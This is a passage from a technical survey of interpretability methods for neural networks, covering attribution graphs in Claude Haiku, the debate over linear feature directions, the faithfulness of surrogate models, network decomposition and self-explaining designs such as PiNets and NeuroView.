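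The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues used only cases where the original model was correct but less than 80% confident. Still, the mismatches on the other half mean that the replacement can't explain everything the original does.

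To explain one output, they therefore built a local version of the model for a single prompt. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, much as Golden did. For each MLP, they also added an error term equal to the difference between the true output and the features' prediction. The local version matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because the error terms add back whatever the features miss.

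An error term affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so nobody can trace where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the active nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

With these parts frozen, each feature's score is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Each feature is therefore a linear classifier whose inputs include other features, which researchers can try to name. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a graph from the prompt to the output.

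#### Adding 36 and 59

In Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the answer's last digit and its approximate size. On the first path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. On the second, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 help activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths make 95 the most likely output.

The model needs the combination features as an intermediate step because a single threshold unit that adds one contribution from each number cannot detect "the sum is 5". If such a unit is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the scores of the second two pairs have the same total as the scores of the first two. The same kind of limit prevents a single linear classifier from detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on.

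Ameisen and colleagues then checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit, which supports the general structure of the graph. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, which is a reason not to trust every detail.

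#### How far the graphs can be trusted

More systematic tests gave similar results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes in the local replacement and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

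A replacement model built from transcoders may reach the same result as the original model in a different way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Its shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer explanation is wrong about how the model gets its answer.

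As with Golden's maps, freezing attention removes part of the explanation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that such cases can make their graphs essentially useless.

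The graphs also take a lot of work to read. The largest replacement for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, and a graph often has hundreds of nodes even after the researchers remove the least influential ones. They grouped related features by hand, partly because features are often narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

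### The dispute over linear directions

These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on how to formulate it, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is much harder to refute, because a single counterexample refutes only the strong one. Evidence for one feature or model also doesn't show that others will behave the same way.

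Plenty of evidence suggests that some features are directions, or close to it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes have repeatedly found single directions for properties such as sentiment, gender and truthfulness, and that changing the activations along those directions reliably changes the related behaviour. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than probing alone because it shows an effect on the output. Layers may also have room for many such features, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number a layer can hold, with each still readable by a linear probe, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

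Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, add a uniqueness theorem. If activations are exact sums of a few directions and the inputs cover enough combinations of features, then any smaller set of directions that also reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. Peng and colleagues admit that such a strong conclusion could count against the hypothesis, since autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features.

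They explain the variation by arguing that a small autoencoder finds only the most common features in its training data and a larger one finds those and more. To test this, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger size tested, up to 131,072 units. This is good evidence that many features don't depend on one particular autoencoder size. But autoencoders of every size break activations into sums of directions, so agreement between them can't show that the model itself uses those directions.

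#### Does the architecture require directions?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a language model's architecture forces it to store features linearly. The last step computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the final activations, and part of each attention step is also a weighted sum. Any feature that these steps read must therefore be readable by a weighted sum in every context where it occurs.

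The argument is sound, but it starts from a definition that contains much of the conclusion, because Saurez and colleagues prove their theorem only for features that a linear step can recover. The theorem also allows a feature to occupy several dimensions, so they need a further assumption to get a single direction. A language model's MLPs can combine several weighted sums in nonlinear ways, so its middle layers may contain features that no single weighted sum can recover. Lee and colleagues make a related point about earlier theoretical work, which proves linearity only for the last layer.

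An experiment by Saurez and colleagues shows that a network with a nonlinear final step can use information that a linear probe can't read. They trained a small network on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear final step with an MLP. The network was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. The experiment supports their claim that the final step shapes how a network stores information.

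#### Features that are not single directions

Lee and colleagues list features that researchers have found in other shapes. Some language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and numbers in spirals. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies which suggest that even refusal and truthfulness, which other researchers had each treated as a single direction, take up several dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for language models, though many features are still close enough to directions for practical use.

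*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes directions that record a value, such as a city's latitude, rather than whether something is present. A threshold unit that reads such a direction can indicate whether a city is north of some line, but not how far north it is.

Threshold units can also appear to work well when the underlying feature isn't a direction. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. A detector pointing at Monday gives Monday a score of 1 and the neighbouring days about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. Seven such units identify all seven days, and each is easy to name. But a list of these units wouldn't show the order of the days around the circle, or that the model could find the day after tomorrow by rotating two-sevenths of a turn.

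## What is lost when fewer linear units are used

Every exact circuit for the example network N needs at least three linear classifiers. The single classifier [x1 + x2 ≥ 1] is easier to read, but whether it is an acceptable replacement depends on which inputs matter.

### One classifier instead of three

N outputs yes when x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 or x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 2. If either input is at least 1, the sum is also at least 1 because the other input can't be negative. The first two conditions are therefore redundant, and the single classifier x1 + x2 ≥ 1 gives the same answer as N everywhere on this square.

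If both inputs can range from −2 to 2, N and the single classifier sometimes disagree. At (1.5, −1), N outputs yes because x1 ≥ 1, but the sum is only 0.5, so the single classifier outputs no. For each x1 between 1 and 2, this happens wherever x2 is between −2 and 1 − x1. These points cover an area of 1.5, and swapping x1 and x2 gives another region of the same size. The full square of inputs has an area of 16, so the classifier disagrees with N on 3/16 of it, or about 19%.

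Whenever the classifier and N disagree, N outputs yes and the classifier outputs no, because N always outputs yes when the sum is at least 1. N outputs yes on an area of 7.5, so the classifier misses 40% of that area. On a square from −L to L, the classifier disagrees with N on (1 − 1/L²)/4 of the area, which approaches a quarter as the square grows.

Other short replacements do better or worse depending on the square:

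| Replacement for N | Disagreement, inputs from 0 to 2 | Disagreement, inputs from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [x1 + x2 ≥ 0] | 1/8 | 5/32 |
| [x1 + x2 ≥ 1] | 0 | 3/16 |
| [x1 ≥ 1] OR [x1 + x2 ≥ 1] | 0 | 3/32 |
| all three classifiers joined by OR | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 makes the single classifier more faithful on the large square and less faithful on the small one. Which threshold gives the better explanation of N therefore depends on the set of inputs chosen.

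*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes this choice part of its definition. An explanation of a network on a region is a model that closely approximates the network there and whose complexity stays below a chosen limit. Complexity might be the number of rules or non-zero weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) sets no limit and instead looks for the surrogate that minimises a weighted sum of unfaithfulness and complexity, so someone still has to choose how much error to accept for a given reduction in complexity.

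### A linear copy of a whole network

The extreme case is to replace the whole network with one linear formula. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well this can work for networks that output a number. If f(x) is the network's output and g(x) is the linear formula that fits it best, the linearity score is

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

A score of 1 means the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and a score of 0 means the best linear formula predicts the output no better than always guessing its average.

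As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. This curve has the same height at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat. The score was about zero, as expected.

The second dataset consists of medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh compared three models by R², the share of the variation in actual costs that a model accounts for:

| Model | R² |
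|---|---|
| Linear regression trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate trained to copy the network | 0.67 |

The network's linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output. The missing 8% can contain nearly everything that made the network better than a linear model, because the network beat linear regression by only 9 percentage points.

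A linear surrogate was certain to predict the costs less well than the network, because the network outperforms the best linear formula. This doesn't explain why the surrogate also did worse than linear regression, which is itself linear. If both are least-squares fits on the same data, they differ only by the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. For R² to drop from 0.78 to 0.67, that part would have to make up about 11 of the 13 percentage points of variance that the network leaves unexplained. A well-trained network should not leave so much easily corrected error, so the 0.67 may partly result from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

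The third dataset shows that a surrogate can be equally faithful to a network on two sets of inputs but less accurate than the network on one and more accurate on the other. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in areas with middle incomes, then also tested it on the lowest and highest tenths of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes, but 0.289 for low incomes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's for middle incomes and 0.086 smaller for high incomes. The network's error was 0.519 for middle incomes and 0.927 for high incomes.

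A surrogate that predicts prices badly can still explain a network well, because a faithful copy should reproduce the network's mistakes. But a surrogate's faithfulness does not show that its weights are the reason the network predicts well.

The linearity score is also a poor guide when only the yes/no answer matters. On the square from 0 to 2, the score for N is 0.75, although one linear classifier gets every answer right. N's output stops rising once it reaches 1, which no linear formula can match. The best linear fit is (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/3, which is at least zero when x1 + x2 ≥ 2/3. Used as a classifier, it is wrong on about 7% of the square. Choosing the linear formula with the best score can therefore miss an equally short one that classifies perfectly.

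Surrogates meant for only a small neighbourhood can also be inaccurate. LIME made errors on clothing images, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fit of LIME's linear models declined steeply as the networks they explained became more complex.

### Agreement near the decision boundary

For a classifier, a natural measure of faithfulness is the share of inputs on which the replacement and the network give the same answer. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages like this can hide important differences, because two models can be equally accurate on test data but have different decision boundaries. The paper measures disagreement only on inputs close to the original network's decision boundary, since requiring identical answers on every possible input would be too strict and usually impossible to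 check.

On the square from −2 to 2, N's boundary consists of two straight pieces of length 2, joined by a diagonal of length √2. The classifier [x1 + x2 ≥ 1] matches the diagonal exactly, but near the other two pieces it outputs no on both sides, so it is wrong on the side where N outputs yes. In a thin strip along the whole boundary, it disagrees with N on about 37% of the area, roughly twice the rate for the whole square.

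Lee and colleagues want to divide a network into parts, one for each class it can output. They require more than agreement with the original network, because a full copy of the network for every class would agree perfectly. Each part must also leave out at least 30% of the network's units, and no two parts may overlap by more than 0.5. Overlap is the number of units that both parts use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses.

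Their procedure, called SAVED, has four steps:

1. **Make one part per class.** Each part starts as a copy of the whole network and compares the score for its class with the highest other score.
2. **Find inputs near the boundary.** The program alters an input until the network's answer changes. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between two inputs with different answers and keeps the half of the interval where the answer changes.
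3. **Remove units.** Training chooses which half of the units each part keeps, while the network's weights stay fixed. It uses both the original data and the inputs from step 2.
4. **Check the result.** The program recombines the parts by picking the class with the highest score. It measures disagreement on the 20% of inputs where the network's top two scores are closest, and the parts pass if it is at most 10%.

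These are the results for BERT-small, a small language model, on two text-sorting tasks. The table also includes Wanda, an existing method for removing less important weights:

| Method and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED, 14 categories (DBPedia-14) | 5.2% | 0.36 | pass |
| SAVED, 4 categories (AG News) | 21.3% | 0.40 | fail |
| Wanda removing single weights, 14 categories | 1.0% | 0.99 | fail |
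| Wanda removing whole units, 14 categories | 38.0% | 0.99 | fail |

Wanda kept almost the same units for every class. When it removed single weights, it preserved the network's answers but barely divided the network, so agreement with the original answers can't be the only requirement.

An overlap of 0.36 doesn't show that the parts are specialised, because two parts that each keep a random half of the network's units would have an overlap of about 1/3. They would share about a quarter of the units and together cover about three quarters.

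Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration. Settings that kept the parts distinct changed too many answers near the boundary, and settings that preserved more answers made the parts nearly identical. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are easier to divide than vision models, which may be right, but their evidence is one small language model that passed on one of two tasks. They also note that the two text tasks differ in several ways, so the number of categories may not explain why the model passed on only one.

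Individual parts can be misleading even when the combination passes. On the 14-category task, the part for one class disagreed with the network on 51% of near-boundary inputs. The other parts compensated for its errors, but someone who studied that part alone would learn little about how the network treats the class.

Agreement near the boundary, even if perfect, also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. Lee and colleagues prove that total disagreement is at most ε + δ, where ε is the disagreement rate near the boundary and δ is a limit on disagreements away from it. The theorem assumes a value for δ, so someone still has to check inputs away from the boundary.

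These parts are smaller neural networks, not linear classifiers, and nobody can read them directly. But the measure applies to any replacement, including a circuit of linear classifiers. It would suit Snyder and Vishwanath's short circuits, which may not be exact for deep networks. Repeatedly testing midpoints works with any number of inputs, so it could also find some boundary patterns in networks too large for a grid search, but it could easily miss others.

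### Networks that end in a readable sum

Another way to get a short explanation is to train a network whose last step is a weighted sum that people can read. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose such a design, which they call a PiNet. Its output is

a + π1(x)·z1 + π2(x)·z2 + …

The designer chooses the features z1, z2 and so on to be quantities that people understand. Each coefficient, such as π1(x), is the output of a neural network applied to the whole input x, so the coefficients can vary with the input, unlike the weights of a linear classifier.

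This sum always equals the output, whereas a surrogate only approximates it. But, as with Golden's maps, more than one formula can be exact for the same input. At (5, −1), N outputs 2, which equals both 0.4·x1 + 0·x2 and 0·x1 − 2·x2, so the sums alone don't show whether to credit x1 or x2.

Lobet and Chiaromonte found the same problem in trained networks. They generated simple images containing squares, circles and triangles, and trained PiNets to detect whether an image contained a triangle. The features were the pixels, so a good explanation would have large coefficients on the pixels that form triangles and small ones elsewhere. They measured this by multiplying the share of triangle pixels that had large coefficients by the share of other pixels that had small ones.

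One version computed the coefficients with a simple layer that was not designed to preserve the image's layout. It classified images very accurately, but its coefficients were close to chance at picking out triangles. Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest that the network had already classified the image in an earlier layer and then produced whatever coefficients gave the right total. They write that "alignment does not guarantee meaningfulness", where alignment means that the explanation directly produces the output.

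Replacing the simple layer with several that do preserve the layout gave much better coefficients. Before any tuning, these PiNets picked out triangles more accurately than Grad-CAM, a common method of using gradients to highlight the relevant parts of an image. When the researchers chose the best cut-off for each method, PiNets needed extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM. Showing a PiNet the correct pixels for just 25 images made its explanations nearly perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

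The researchers could recognise good coefficients because they had drawn the triangles themselves. In most applications nobody knows in advance which pixels should matter, and the exact sum doesn't show whether the coefficients are sensible.

In a second experiment, a PiNet learned to map floods from satellite images using training data that gave only the number of flooded pixels in each image, not their positions. It correctly marked 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on full maps. This version of PiNet replaced every feature with 1, so the final step only added up how much water the network had found. The map is useful, but the sum does not explain how the network recognised water in any pixel.

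Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *NeuroView*, had earlier tried the opposite arrangement. They connected every unit in every layer directly to one wide linear classifier, after converting each unit's output to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier's weights are the same for every image, but its inputs are hidden units whose meanings nobody has specified. The designs differ in which part of the final sum people can read:

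| Design | What the final sum adds up | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | activations from the last hidden layer | fixed |
| NeuroView | outputs of units in every layer | fixed |
| Self-explaining neural network | learned features | vary with the input |
| PiNet | features chosen by people | vary with the input |

Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise self-explaining networks, an older design, because neither their features nor their coefficients are easy to understand. They describe their own design, PiNet, as moving the black box from the features to the coefficients. They call a model readable if its output is a simple combination of understandable features and coefficients. This standard is weaker than being able to predict what the model will do on a new input, because a person can't work out a PiNet's coefficients without running the network.

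NeuroView's accuracy was close to that of standard networks. On ten types of scene, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for five of the six network designs and rose from 79.6% to 89.6% for the sixth, AlexNet. But one version had 2,752 units, so it needed 27,520 weights to distinguish ten classes.

Barberan and colleagues used a separate method, Network Dissection, to match each unit with a visual concept, then added up the weights for each concept. Chequered textures counted most in favour of "ballroom" and sky counted most against it. These summaries are plausible, but they depend on Network Dissection having labelled the units correctly. The weights show only each unit's direct effect on the answer. A unit in an early layer also affects the answer indirectly, through later units that use its output and have their own weights.

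### Redrawing a network and tracing the result back

A network designed for readability can replace an existing one, but reading it doesn't explain the network it replaces. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, describe this as a trade-off. The more freely a method can redraw a network, the more likely it is to find natural units, but the harder it becomes to trace those units back to the original. They arrange methods by how closely the new version must follow the old one:

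| What the new version must match | Example | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original units, unchanged | attention heads | functions spread over several units, or several functions inside one |
| Each component separately | transcoders for single layers | patterns that span components |
| Only the behaviour of the whole network | attribution graphs | which original component does what |
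| Nothing | networks trained from scratch with few connections | the original network |

Rules extracted from single neurons stay close to the original network because a reader can compare each rule with its neuron. That comparison isn't possible with a single linear surrogate or with an AND/OR circuit that matches only the network's answers. PiNets and NeuroView are trained from scratch, so they belong in the last row.

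Gauderis and colleagues also propose measuring complexity in bits, counting both the parts and the connections between them. In their example, a linear classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram:

| Version | Diagram | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large classifier | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
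| Separate paths for animal and colour | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The second version has more parts, but it is shorter overall because each path includes only the weights it needs. Counting only units would have favoured the first version. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of bits is arbitrary. Counting connections matters more when a circuit reuses the same classifiers many times.

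They then prove a "parsimony criterion": redrawing a network gives a shorter explanation overall if the saving in bits is at least as large as the extra effort of interpreting the new parts. This follows from defining the total as description length plus interpretation effort. The criterion is a useful reminder that a compressed network can be harder to understand, but the effort depends on the reader, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. They also prove that compression always helps if versions of the network that measure as shorter are also easier to interpret. Whether this holds for any practical measure of length is an empirical question.

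### Which losses are unavoidable

A circuit that lacks an atom for one of the hyperplanes on the network's boundary must give wrong answers somewhere nearby, but the proof doesn't establish how many. If the earlier boundary with 1,000 sides is a regular polygon, 20 linear classifiers joined by AND can cover about 98.4% of its area. Covering the remaining 1.6% takes 980 more. For a trained network, only testing can show whether a similar reduction is possible.

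Making weights easier to read by setting even a small one to zero also provably changes some answers when inputs can take any value, because it moves the boundary. With true/false inputs, weights can sometimes be simplified without changing any answers. For example, the neuron with weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 reduced exactly to "at least two of A, B, not-C".

Only experiments support the claim that readable weights reduce accuracy only slightly. Chu and colleagues' non-negative, sparse networks were almost as accurate as their ordinary ones, and NeuroView usually matched the accuracy of standard networks. But both results concern newly trained networks, not simplified versions of existing ones.

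An explanation that works on a set of inputs also works on any part of it, so the shortest explanation never gets longer when the set shrinks, but how much shorter it gets varies widely. When Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that applied to their training examples, the income network's list shrank by more than 95%, while the car network's list shrank by only about 10%.

If an explanation covers only some inputs, the reader needs to know which ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid models in which a readable component handles some inputs and a black box handles the rest, and defines a model's transparency as the share the readable component handles. For N on the square from −2 to 2, we could use [x1 + x2 ≥ 1] when neither input is negative and run the network otherwise. This hybrid matches N exactly, and its readable component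 covers a quarter of the square. The single classifier agrees with N on 13/16 of the square, but specifying where requires the conditions x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1, which are the two classifiers that the shorter explanation left out.
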